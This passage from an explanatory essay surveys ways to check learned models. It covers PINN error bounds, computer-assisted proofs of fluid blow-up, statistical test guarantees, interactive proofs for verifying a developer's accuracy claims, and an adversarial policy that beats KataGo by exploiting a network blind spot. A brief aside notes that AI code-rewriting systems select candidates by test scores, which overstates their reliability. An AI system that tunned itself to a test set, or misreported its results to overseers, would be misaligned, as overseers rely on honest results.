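Bunel and colleagues also compared a network with basis pursuit for 30 numbers and 15 measurements. They proved that the network was right on every allowed input, and used an exact search to find an input on which basis pursuit fails. The comparison favours the network, because basis pursuit does not use the fact that every nonzero entry is at least 0.5. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that experts could probably design a better textbook method for this case, but argue that a network is easier to adapt, since it only needs new training data and sometimes a change to the verifier. In another experiment,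 the verifier proved the correctness of a network for 15 numbers that received five ordinary measurements and four that revealed only whether a quantity was above a threshold.

If the verifier has no bugs, these proofs rule out failure on every input the specification covers. But each proof covers only one network, one measurement matrix and one size, whereas merge sort's proof covers lists of every length. If the matrix changes, a network must be trained and verified again. The specification also assumes exact measurements, so the proof does not apply to noisy ones. Fifty numbers is small for practical compressed sensing, where a signal may be an image with a million pixels.

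Later proofs about small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers instead give a lower bound on accuracy, and rely on an explanation of how the network works.

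## Physics simulation: bounding the error from the equations

A network that predicts how heat spreads or how air flows past a wing can usually be compared with a numerical solver, the textbook method, which divides space and time into small cells and approximates the equations of physics on them. The solver makes errors too, so a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong. The equation itself is an exact specification, and a program can check the network against it by differentiating the network's formula and substituting the formula and its derivatives into the equation.

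The residual is the amount by which a proposed solution fails to satisfy its equation. A small residual does not always mean a small error, but for many equations mathematicians have proved an inequality of the form

error ≤ *C* × residual

with a known constant *C*. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the true solution, so a program can compute it once the network has given its answer. This is an a posteriori error bound. Like a checker, it works however the network arrived at the answer.

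### A worked example

Take the equation −*u*″ = *f* for *x* between 0 and 1, with *u* = 0 at both ends. It describes a stretched string, where *f* is the load on each part and *u* is how far the string moves. Suppose that a network proposes *v*, which is also zero at both ends. Its residual is *r* = *f* + *v*″. Since *f* = −*u*″, the error *e* = *u* − *v* satisfies

−*e*″ = *r*.

This is the original equation again, with the residual as the load. To solve it, write *r* as a sum of sine waves, *r*₁ sin(π*x*) + *r*₂ sin(2π*x*) + … Differentiating sin(*k*π*x*) twice multiplies it by −*k*²π², so

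*e* = (*r*₁/π²) sin(π*x*) + (*r*₂/4π²) sin(2π*x*) + …

Every wave in the error is smaller than the matching wave in the residual by a factor of at least π². The L2 norm, written ‖*e*‖, is the square root of the integral of *e*², and it follows that

‖*e*‖ ≤ ‖*r*‖/π².

A residual with norm 0.01 therefore guarantees an error of at most about 0.001.

The true error may be much smaller than the bound. If *f* = 1 everywhere, the solution is *x*(1 − *x*)/2, which rises to 0.125 in the middle. The approximation 0.129 sin(π*x*) has a residual of 0.435, so the bound is 0.044, but the actual error is only 0.0035. This is because nearly all of the residual is in waves with three or more humps, and solving the equation divides the size of those waves by at least 9π².

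The bound also requires *v* to have the correct values at both ends. Adding *x* to the true solution leaves its second derivative unchanged, so the residual is still zero, but the answer is wrong by 1 at the right-hand end.

The constant depends on the equation. For −*u*″ − 9.8*u* = *f*, it is 1/(π² − 9.8), or about 14, so a residual of 0.01 can mean an error as large as 0.14. The constant is large because this equation is close to resonance, where a small load can produce a large movement.

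### Between the sampled points

Many networks that solve equations are physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which Maziar Raissi and colleagues described in a 2019 paper. The training program needs no solved examples. It picks points in the domain and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared residual at those points.

A network can do perfectly at the sampled points and still be wrong. Suppose that *f* = 1 and the training points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

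*v*(*x*) = (cos(20π*x*) − 1)/(400π²)

is zero at both ends, and −*v*″ = cos(20π*x*), which equals 1 at all eleven points. The training loss is exactly zero. But *v* never gets further from zero than about 0.0005, while the true solution rises to 0.125. Over the whole interval, the residual has norm 1.22, so the bound on the error is 0.124 (the actual error is 0.092). Drawing new random points at each training step makes this particular failure unlikely, but no finite set of points rules out a narrow spike between them.

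Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, therefore bound the residual over the whole continuous domain. Their method, ∂-CROWN, extends the bound propagation described in the previous section to a network's derivatives. They applied it to networks for four equations. Turning the residual bound into an error bound still takes an inequality like the one for the string.

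*Trustworthy AI in Numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) combines the two steps. Its algorithm divides the domain into small square cells and computes the residual at the centre of each. It uses the network's weights to work out how fast the residual can change within the cell. Combining the results from all the cells gives an upper limit on the norm of the residual, and therefore on the error. If this limit is below the user's tolerance, the algorithm accepts the network. Otherwise it halves the width of the cells and starts again.

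For the misleading solution above, the residual is 1 − cos(20π*x*), whose slope reaches 20π, or about 63. At that slope, a residual of zero at the centre of a cell 0.1 wide could grow to 3.1 by the edge, so finding zeros at the eleven points guarantees almost nothing about the size of the residual between them.

Haugen and colleagues tested the algorithm on the heat equation for a rod of length 2, with both ends held at zero and a starting temperature of sin(π*x*). The network had two hidden layers of 100 units. They multiplied its output by 1 − *x*², which makes the predicted temperature exactly zero at the ends. For this problem, the error at any time is at most √2 times the norm of the residual, plus the norm of the error in the starting temperature.

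On the finest grid, which has about 3.2 billion cells, the algorithm proved that the residual's norm is below 0.0038, so the residual adds at most 0.0053 to the error. But the published results list the square of the error in the starting temperature as about 1.03, so as printed the example does not certify a small error. The correct starting temperature has norm 1, so a network that returned zero everywhere would have a slightly better bound. The 1.03 may be a mistake, since leaving out the subtraction of the correct temperature would give roughly the same number.

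The finest grid took about ten hours on one graphics processor. Adding a second space dimension with the same spacing would multiply the number of cells by 80,000 and increase the running time to about 90 years. The method for second and third derivatives, which the heat equation needs, covers only networks with two hidden layers. The formulas grow quickly as layers are added.

The algorithm Haugen and colleagues give for a single network can only accept the network or continue with smaller cells, although they write that their algorithms detect and reject inaccurate networks. The algorithm may run forever even if the network is accurate. A ripple with 1,000 humps, each a millionth high, hardly affects a solution's values, but it changes the second derivative by nearly 10. Haugen and colleagues prove that if a series of networks converges to the true solution, derivatives included, then running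 the algorithm on all of them in turn will eventually certify one.

Proving that a network is wrong requires a lower bound on its error. In *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025) compute both lower and upper bounds from the residual. They handle domains with complicated shapes by relating them to simpler ones on which fast standard solvers work.

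### How often networks beat standard solvers

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) describes PINNs as orders of magnitude slower than standard solvers on ordinary problems, where the equation and the starting conditions are known. They therefore lack the speed advantage that might make ten hours of checking worthwhile. Because PINNs are so slow, the review left them out and looked at other learned solvers for fluid-related equations. Of the 82 articles it found, 76 claimed to outperform a standard numerical method and four reported doing worse.

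McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 had compared the network with a weak baseline, meaning an unfairly slow version of the standard approach. They considered 14 comparisons fair and were unsure about two. Their first rule for a fair comparison is that both methods must have the same accuracy or the same running time. On a two-dimensional grid, making the cells and time steps eight times larger cuts a solver's work by a factor of about 500. A network that is only as accurate as the coarse solver, and no faster, could therefore look 500 times faster if it were compared with the fine one. Their second rule is that the numerical method must be efficient for the equation being solved.

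They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. One network that its developers had reported as 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. Two others, reported as about 1,000 times faster, were only seven times faster.

Unfavourable comparisons also tend to go unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles on PINNs. They had reason to think the researchers knew that standard solvers were faster, but only seven of the articles mentioned the difference in efficiency anywhere. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 made the claim in the abstract.

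The 79% figure comes from a search for articles that ended in April 2023, and it excludes weather models. In 2024, Tamara Grossmann and colleagues compared PINNs with the finite element method, a standard solver, on three kinds of equation. The PINNs did not beat it on solution time and accuracy together, though they were sometimes faster to evaluate once trained.

### Searching for singularities

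A slow network can still be useful if it finds a solution that standard solvers cannot. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) uses PINNs for this purpose and explicitly does not propose them as general-purpose solvers. It searches for cases where the equations of fluid flow blow up, meaning that a smooth starting state develops infinite velocities or gradients in finite time.

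Some blow-ups are stable, meaning that nearby starting states also lead to them. Others are unstable, so the slightest disturbance leads to a different outcome. An ordinary simulation, which moves forward in small time steps, misses unstable blow-ups because its rounding errors disturb the solution.

Wang and colleagues avoided time steps by looking for self-similar solutions, which keep the same shape while they shrink and steepen. If the blow-up happens at time 1, such a solution has the form

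φ(*x*, *t*) = (1 − *t*)^*k* Φ(*y*), with *y* = *x*/(1 − *t*)^(1 + λ).

Substituting this into the original equation removes time and leaves an equation for the fixed shape Φ. The number λ determines how quickly the solution shrinks, as well as the exponent *k*. Smooth solutions seem to exist only for isolated values of λ.

The networks were small, with at most tens of thousands of weights. The researchers built known properties of the solution into them, such as its symmetry and how it fades at large distances. They also used a more precise optimizer than usual and, for some solutions, trained a second network to correct the first one's remaining error.

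| Equation | Solutions found | Largest residual, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow | one stable, two unstable | 10⁻¹³ for the stable and first unstable, 10⁻⁷ for the second unstable |
| Flow through a porous material | one stable, three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq, closely related to three-dimensional flow with a boundary | one stable, three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

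A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), confirmed a fourth unstable solution for the porous material.

These residuals are very small, but Wang and colleagues measured them on a dense grid of points, so the gaps between points are unchecked. It is also not obvious that an exact solution exists nearby.

### From an approximate solution to a proof

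A computer-assisted proof can close both gaps. The idea also works for ordinary numbers. To prove that *x*² = 2 has a solution near 1.4, write *x* = 1.4 + *e*. Then

2.8*e* = 0.04 − *e*².

The 0.04 is the residual, and *e*² is tiny when *e* is small, so *e* should be about 0.04/2.8 = 0.014.

To make this rigorous, let δ be the size of the residual. Let *K* limit how much solving the linear part can magnify a load, which is the role of 1/π² in the string example. Let *M* limit the quadratic part, so that its size is at most *M* times the square of the error's size. If

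4*K*²*M*δ < 1,

then an exact solution exists within 2*K*δ of the approximate one. Here *K* = 1/2.8, *M* = 1 and δ = 0.04, so the left-hand side is about 0.02. An exact solution therefore lies within 0.029 of 1.4, and the true distance is 0.014.

If *K* is 1,000 and *M* is 1, the residual must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Wang and colleagues note that PINNs commonly reach errors of only about 10⁻³, which is too large for a proof. They consider 10⁻¹³ enough for the CCF equation, and in 2025 they were still preparing that proof. For a fluid equation, finding a valid *K* can be the hardest part. The computer must use interval arithmetic throughout so that rounding cannot invalidate the result. The finished proof does not depend on trusting the network, which only supplied a starting point.

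Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou used a proof of this type to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up next to a boundary. According to Quanta Magazine (2022), they spent a few years finding a suitable self-similar approximation. Another team found the same self-similar shape with a PINN.

Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also began with an approximate solution in their 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. They built the approximation numerically and used rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact solution, as Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Tao does not say whether a neural network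 produced the approximation.

*Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026), from Anima Anandkumar's group at Caltech, announced a candidate singularity that a network found for the Euler equations without a boundary. The group reports that PINNs often converge to a trivial solution on such problems. A fluid at rest, for example, satisfies the Euler equations with a residual of zero. Because a small residual doesn't show that the network has found a nontrivial solution, the researchers added constraints to steer it away from trivial ones. They then converted the network's output to splines (smooth curves made of simple pieces), which are easier to bound tightly. Tao (2026) called the candidate promising but noted that a rigorous proof of its stability was still lacking.

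### When small errors grow

Heat diffusion smooths away errors, so the constant in Haugen and colleagues' bound does not grow with time. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, and so does the constant.

Suppose errors double every second. An error of one part in a trillion becomes as large as the answer after about 40 seconds. After a minute, the bound still holds but is too large to rule out any plausible answer. Keeping the bound useful for another ten seconds requires a residual about 1,000 times smaller.

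Comparing the network with a standard solver does not help, because the solver's errors grow just as quickly. Two accurate solvers that start from the same state will eventually disagree completely, so a solver's disagreement with a network at that stage is not evidence against the network. For long runs, researchers usually compare averages, such as the mean temperature or the typical distance between atoms. A chaotic simulation can get these averages right even after its details have become unpredictable, but the error bounds above do not apply to the averages.

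### Molecular simulations and conservation checks

Simulations of molecules are chaotic too. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly, and repeats. Simulating one nanosecond typically takes about a million of these steps. Accurate forces require slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so researchers train neural networks to predict them faster.

The usual test of a learned force model compares its predicted forces with quantum-mechanical ones for a fixed set of atomic positions. *Forces are not Enough* (2022) ran simulations with several such models and found that accuracy on this test was a poor guide to the quality of the simulation. Some simulations became unstable. In a long simulation, the model's errors affect the later positions for which it must predict forces. A slightly wrong force can push two atoms closer together than in any training example, and the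 next prediction is then likely to be worse. The model thus causes a distribution shift that the test cannot measure, because the test set contains no such positions.

Conservation laws provide another check that needs no reference solution. Total energy and momentum stay constant in an isolated system, so a simulation in which they drift must be wrong. Suppose a particle circles a centre that attracts it like a spring, and the model gets the force right except for an extra push along the direction of motion, equal to 1% of the true force. The model would score very well on a force test, but the push adds energy on every lap and doubles the total in about 11 laps. An energy check would catch the error long before the orbit looked absurd.

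Developers can make a learned model conserve energy by having the network predict the energy and calculating the forces from its slope. The simulation then conserves the predicted energy, apart from errors due to the size of the time steps, but the prediction itself may be wrong. For example, a model of a spring that is 10% too stiff still conserves its own energy, but it oscillates about 5% too fast, and after ten oscillations it is moving in the opposite direction to the real spring. Checking against the true energy would expose the mistake, but for molecules that requires the slow quantum-mechanical calculations that the model was meant to replace.

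A model can even pass a conservation check by predicting no change. In an insulated rod that is hot at one end, the temperature evens out while the total heat stays constant, so a model that keeps the initial temperatures conserves heat exactly but gets the later temperatures wrong. A network can also predict orbits accurately without having learned Newton's law of gravity, as a later section describes.

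Many simulations also let the system exchange energy with its surroundings. To keep a molecule at a fixed temperature, for example, the program adds or removes energy as it runs. Total energy then no longer has to stay constant, and these adjustments can hide a fault in the forces by removing the extra energy the fault creates.

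## What a test sample can guarantee

Certificates, residuals and conservation laws all rely on a property that a correct answer must have. Nobody knows such a property for tasks like predicting film ratings, but an overseer can still run the model on problems with known answers and count the failures. From that count, the overseer can calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the model fails on other problems from the same source.

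### The rule of three

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *n* inputs independently. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left-hand side is close to *e*^(−*np*), so *np* is about ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If *n* tests produce no failures, the limit is therefore about 3/*n*.

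After 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. A single failure in *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.047% for 10,000 tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion at the same confidence takes about three billion tests with no failures, or 95 years at one test a second. A later section describes attempts to estimate accuracy from a model's weights, without sampling.

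The 95% describes the test method, not the particular model. If a model's failure rate is above the limit, the test will find at least one failure at least 95% of the time. If the test finds no failures, the chance that the model's failure rate is below the limit also depends on how reliable the model was likely to be before the test.

The limit doesn't show which inputs fail. For the sorting model that drops repeated values, 10,000 tests on random numbers up to a million without a failure would give a limit about ten times the true failure rate. That limit is correct, but it doesn't identify repeated values as the problem. A targeted search may find such a fault much sooner, but if it finds nothing, it gives no limit on the failure rate.

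### Hoeffding's inequality

Often the tester wants to know an average, such as the average error. Suppose that every measurement lies between 0 and 1. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that, for *n* independent measurements,

Pr[true average ≥ measured average + *t*] ≤ *e*^(−2*nt*²).

The right-hand side is 5% when *t* is about √(3/(2*n*)), which is 0.012 for 10,000 tests. If a model fails 5% of those tests, its true failure rate is below 6.2%, with 95% confidence. Halving *t* takes four times as many tests.

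The margin grows with the range of the measurements. In the matrix completion experiment, every entry lies between −2 and 2, so the squared error can be as large as 16 even if the tester clips the network's answers to that range. With 10,000 matrices, the margin is then 16 × 0.012, or about 0.2, which is much larger than the network's measured error of 0.0128. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take nearly 400 million matrices. The tester can instead use inequalities that account for how much the measurements vary, or choose a tolerance and count the answers that miss it, so that each measurement is either 0 or 1.

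### Planted answers

Generating hundreds of millions of test matrices is feasible. Gopalani and colleagues trained their network on 12.8 million matrices. They built each full matrix before hiding any of it, so the tester knows the hidden entries without running a completion algorithm. The test can therefore measure a network even if it is better than every known algorithm.

The same method works for other problems. A tester can choose a sparse list and compute its measurements, or choose true and false values for a set of variables and write a formula that those values satisfy.

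Planting can leave traces, however. Suppose the tester writes random clauses with three variables each and keeps only those that the chosen assignment makes true. There are eight ways to place the "nots" in a clause, and the assignment makes seven of them true. In those seven, each literal is true four times and false three times. A variable that is true in the planted assignment will therefore tend to appear more often without "not" than with it. In a long enough formula, counting these appearances is enough to find the assignment. A model that had learned to count them would do very well on these formulas but might be useless on formulas from circuit design.

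The planted answer may also not be the only reasonable one. No method can recover about 2% of the hidden entries in the 7 by 7 experiment, and for those entries a test counts any valid completion other than the planted one as an error.

Real tables differ from planted ones too. Viewers choose which films to watch, so the missing ratings are not a random selection, and the ratings need not be exactly low-rank. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, point out that evaluations rarely aim to measure how a model performs on the synthetic data itself.

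### Bounds computed from the training data

A good score on the training sample is not reliable evidence that a network will solve new problems, because the training program selected the weights for doing well on that sample. A network that had memorised the sample would score perfectly. This is a difficulty for a developer who has few problems with known answers and would like to use the training sample as evidence too.

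One remedy is a margin that holds for every possible model at once. For *K* models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(20*K*)/(2*n*)). A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so the margin stays above 1 until the sample has more than 11 million examples. Below that size, the bound rules out no failure rate, and researchers call it vacuous. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), classical generalization bounds are often vacuous for modern networks, even though they use subtler measures of complexity than a count of settings.

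PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, depend instead on how far training moved the weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer chooses a probability distribution over weights, *P*₀, before seeing the training data. Training produces another distribution, *P*. In the version that Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, use, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

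kl(*R̂* ‖ *R*) ≤ (KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀) + ln(*N*/δ)) / *N*.

- *N* is the number of training problems.
- *R̂* is the average failure rate on those problems when the weights are random draws from *P*.
- *R* is the same average on new problems, which is the unknown.
- kl(*q* ‖ *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) measures the gap between two failure rates.
- KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀) measures how far *P* is from *P*₀. If both are normal distributions with variance σ² for every weight, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

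A program then finds the largest *R* that satisfies the inequality.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach in 2017 to get the first bounds below 100% for networks with far more weights than training examples. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One network had *N* = 55,000, *R̂* = 2.8% and a KL term of about 5,100, so the right-hand side is 0.094 and the largest possible *R* is 16%. The measured error on new digits was 3.4%. When they trained a network on random labels, which nobody can predict, the KL term rose to about 200,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should.

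María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues lowered the limit to about 1.5% in 2021, for a network with a measured error of about 1% in recognising all ten digits. They used part of the training data to choose *P*₀ and the rest to compute the bound. For networks in general, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still describes the best bounds as much weaker than estimates from a separate test sample.

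The formula also applies to a model that draws its weights at random from *P*, while most users run one fixed network. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (Ranjan, Park and Stellato, 2026) notes that PAC-Bayes bounds for a fixed model include an extra penalty.

### Guarantees for learned optimizers

Useful bounds are easier to get when training determines only part of an algorithm. An optimizer starts from a trial answer and improves it step by step. In a learned optimizer, training determines the starting point or the rule for each step, so the textbook proof that the steps lead to the right answer may no longer hold.

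Sampling can improve on the theory even for a textbook optimizer. Sambharya and Stellato used one to track a vehicle from noisy position readings. Their worst-case estimate for the tightest tolerance was 640 billion steps. Using 1,000 random problems, they guaranteed with 99% confidence that 328 steps are enough for 90% of such problems. The worst-case figure also covers the other 10%. With only ten problems, the method gave no guarantee at the 90% level.

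Sambharya and Stellato trained optimizers on 50,000 problems by minimizing the PAC-Bayes bound itself. One task was to recover a sparse list of 512 numbers from 256 noisy measurements in ten steps. The table shows the squared error as a percentage of the list's squared size. On nine problems in ten, the error is no larger than the figure shown, and the guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

| Optimizer | Learned weights | Measured error | Guaranteed error |
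|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA (textbook) | none | 98% | – |
| FISTA (textbook) | none | 69% | – |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | 74% | 100% |
| TiLISTA | 131,000 | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| ALISTA | 20 | 0.11% | 0.32% |
| GLISTA | 50 | 0.008% | 0.013% |

The guarantees for the last three are far better than the textbook methods' measured results. LISTA's guarantee of at most 100% error is worthless, since answering with all zeros achieves the same. Sambharya and Stellato attribute this to LISTA's very large number of weights, which makes the KL term large. TiLISTA also has many weights, but *P*₀ was centred on a good matrix computed without training data, so training probably did not have to move them far.

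A bound can also be too loose to be useful because of how the developer measures error. In *Deep FlexQP*, Oshin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained a solver for quadratic programs, a common type of optimization problem. They first measured the remaining error as a fraction of the initial error. Most of these fractions were 0.01 or less, and the bound was so loose that even solvers without learning did better than it. With 500 training problems and 95% confidence, for example, the PAC-Bayes formula cannot give a limit below 0.018, even if training doesn't change the weights.

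Switching to a logarithmic scale then gave a much tighter bound. If the best available solution has a residual of one in a million, a residual of one in a thousand scores 0.5 on this scale. Any residual of 1 or more scores 1, so the bound does not limit how bad the worst answers are.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a range for each answer instead of a failure rate for the model. Suppose a tester runs the matrix completion network on 999 planted problems, each with one entry to fill in, and sorts the errors by size. If the 900th smallest error is 0.18, the tester reports every new answer as "plus or minus 0.18".

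If the new problem comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. So there is at least a 90% chance that its error is no larger than the 900th smallest of the other 999 errors. This holds for any model, even a program that fills in 0 every time, although that program would get a wider range.

The 90% is an average over all problems. The ranges could miss nearly all of the 2% of entries that nobody can recover and still be right 90% of the time overall. A tester can calibrate such a group separately, but has to know in advance which groups matter. Coverage may also be much lower among the cases that an overseer acts on, such as a model's most extreme predictions. When a range misses, the method doesn't indicate how far off the answer is.

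### Independence, unchanged inputs and fresh tests

All these guarantees require independent tests. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 problems with 100 near-copies of each, a run with no failures gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, not 0.03%. Entries in the same matrix share factors, so they do not count as separate tests either. For an experiment on controlling a small drone, Sambharya and Stellato collected problems from simulated flights, where one moment resembles the next, and then drew from this collection at random. The draws are independent, but the guarantee applies to the collection, not to new flights.

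The guarantee also requires the inputs in use to come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can be at most ten times higher, so 10,000 tests without a failure still give a limit of 0.3%. Often nobody knows how large this factor is. The sorting model's failure rate rises from 0.003% to 25% when the numbers it sorts are ages.

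Ranjan and colleagues measured the effect on learned step sizes for fitting a statistical model. Step sizes trained for the best average result solved the most problems when the problems were like those in training. After the researchers rescaled the data, these step sizes solved almost no problems to the tighter tolerances, even with more steps. Step sizes trained for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training sample solved every rescaled problem to a tolerance of one in a thousand.

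Their theorem covers any shift within that distance, but the distance has to be large enough to allow for sampling error. In the simplest version of the theorem, with ten steps, halving the distance requires roughly 2^89 times as many training problems. The researchers therefore chose the distance in their experiments by testing different values on held-out data. The method applies to step sizes and similar numbers, not to whole networks.

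Finally, the developer must not have used the test to choose the model. Suppose 100 models each fail 1% of the time, and a developer runs all of them on the same 300 problems. Each model has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so about five will. The developer picks one of these and wrongly reports a failure rate below 1%. Allowing for 100 candidates raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 2.5%. This correction works only if the developer chose all the candidates before seeing any results, but AI systems that rewrite code often use test scores to decide what to try next. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their evolved SAT solvers on the following year's formulas.

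### Checking a developer's accuracy claim

The developer often has far more data than the overseer. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) describes a seller who offers a buyer a model with 80% accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, 600 labelled examples are enough to confirm the figure to within five percentage points. They do not show whether 80% is good for the task, since another model might reach 95%.

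*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) introduced PAC verification, in which an untrusted prover helps a verifier find a rule whose error is at most ε above that of the best rule in some class. The verifier very probably ends up with such a rule if the prover is honest, and very probably does not accept a worse one if the prover cheats.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a yes-or-no outcome depends on only *k* of *n* yes-or-no inputs. With 10,000 inputs and *k* = 3, there are about 167 billion possible sets of three inputs. With a prover's help, the number of random examples the verifier needs grows with 2^*k* but does not depend on *n*. For another class of functions, the verifier first estimates how strong the best patterns in the data are, without identifying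 them. The prover must then name patterns of that strength.

An untrusted prover sometimes gives the verifier little or no help. Goldwasser and colleagues found a class of functions for which verifying takes almost as many examples as learning. Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, proved that in many settings, mainly problems about quantum systems, a verifier with limited resources gains nothing from such a prover.

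### Spot-checking the developer's results

If the overseer only wants to confirm an accuracy figure, the developer can do most of the checking. The overseer draws 10,000 fresh inputs and sends them to the developer, who reports whether the model was right on each. The overseer then checks 300 of these reports at random. To raise the apparent accuracy by one percentage point, the developer has to lie about at least 100 inputs. The chance that 300 random checks miss every lie is about 0.99^300, or 5%, which again matches the rule of three.

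In general, confirming accuracy to within a gap *g* takes about 1/*g*² inputs but only about 1/*g* checks by the overseer. Needing fewer checks saves work when answers are hard to judge, as when an expert has to read them. Couteau and colleagues proved that no method can use substantially fewer checks, and that the overseer generally still needs about 1/*g*² fresh real-world inputs. With synthetic inputs from an agreed generator, about 1/*g* are enough, because the two sides can exchange short random seeds instead of the inputs.

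Experts also disagree when grading. If the developer's and overseer's graders differ by κ on average, the method of Couteau and colleagues works only when *g* is more than 2κ. If they differ by 2%, for example, the method cannot confirm an accuracy figure to within 4% or less. Couteau and colleagues assume that the overseer collects the inputs after training ends and that the developer does not change the model during the check.

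### Two competing provers

To find out whether a new model beats an old one, the overseer can ignore every input on which the two agree, since both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a network and a textbook algorithm disagree on 500 of 10,000 inputs. The overseer finds the right answers for a random 100 of these, and the network is right on 80 and the algorithm on 15. The network's error rate is then lower by about 5% × (0.80 − 0.15), or three percentage points.

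*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) reduces the number of right answers the overseer must find from 100 to one. Two provers compete, and at least one is honest. The overseer asks both for the right answers. If they ever disagree, the overseer finds the right answer for one disputed input and from then on believes whichever prover gave it. This suits tasks such as predicting how proteins interact, where finding one right answer may require a laboratory experiment.

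Ordinary sampling fails when both models are very accurate. If one is wrong on one input in a billion and the other on two, a random sample of practical size will probably contain no disagreements. Canetti and colleagues designed a protocol in which the provers supply random inputs on which the models disagree, and the overseer can confirm that the selection is fair. The chosen model's error rate is then at most a small percentage higher than the better model's, however small both rates are. But the provers may have to run the models on every possible input, and Canetti and colleagues give evidence that no general method avoids this.

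The overseer must also know the distribution of inputs and be able to find the right answer for any input it chooses. Canetti and colleagues proved that, unless it has both, the overseer needs at least about 1/η samples to choose a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's. An overseer of weather forecasts can't find the right answer for any input it chooses, because it has only the weather that actually happened.

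## Finding the inputs on which a model fails

A test sample puts an upper bound on how often a model fails, but it may not reveal the failure region, the set of inputs on which the model's error exceeds the tolerance. An overseer needs to know the probability that a random test input falls in this region. The overseer also needs to know how easily an opponent or a change of setting can lead the model into it, because a region that random inputs are very unlikely to hit can still be very easy to reach.

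Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and its error exceeds the tolerance only when all 20 are "yes". If all combinations are equally likely, this one has a probability of about one in a million, and 100,000 random tests will miss it 91% of the time. But suppose the error grows slightly with every "yes". A search program can then start with any combination, flip the inputs one at a time, and keep each flip that raises the error. It reaches the failure in at most 21 runs of the model. If the error is the same for every other combination, the program has to try combinations one by one, which takes about half a million runs on average.

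A change of setting can have a similar effect without an opponent. If each input is "yes" 90% of the time when the model is in use, the same model fails on 12% of inputs.

### The attack on KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. Before each move, it searches through continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning.

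Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, first old, weak versions and then stronger ones. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo. It also beat the unpatched version:

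| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

This adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's network misjudges the danger, so KataGo usually defends too late.

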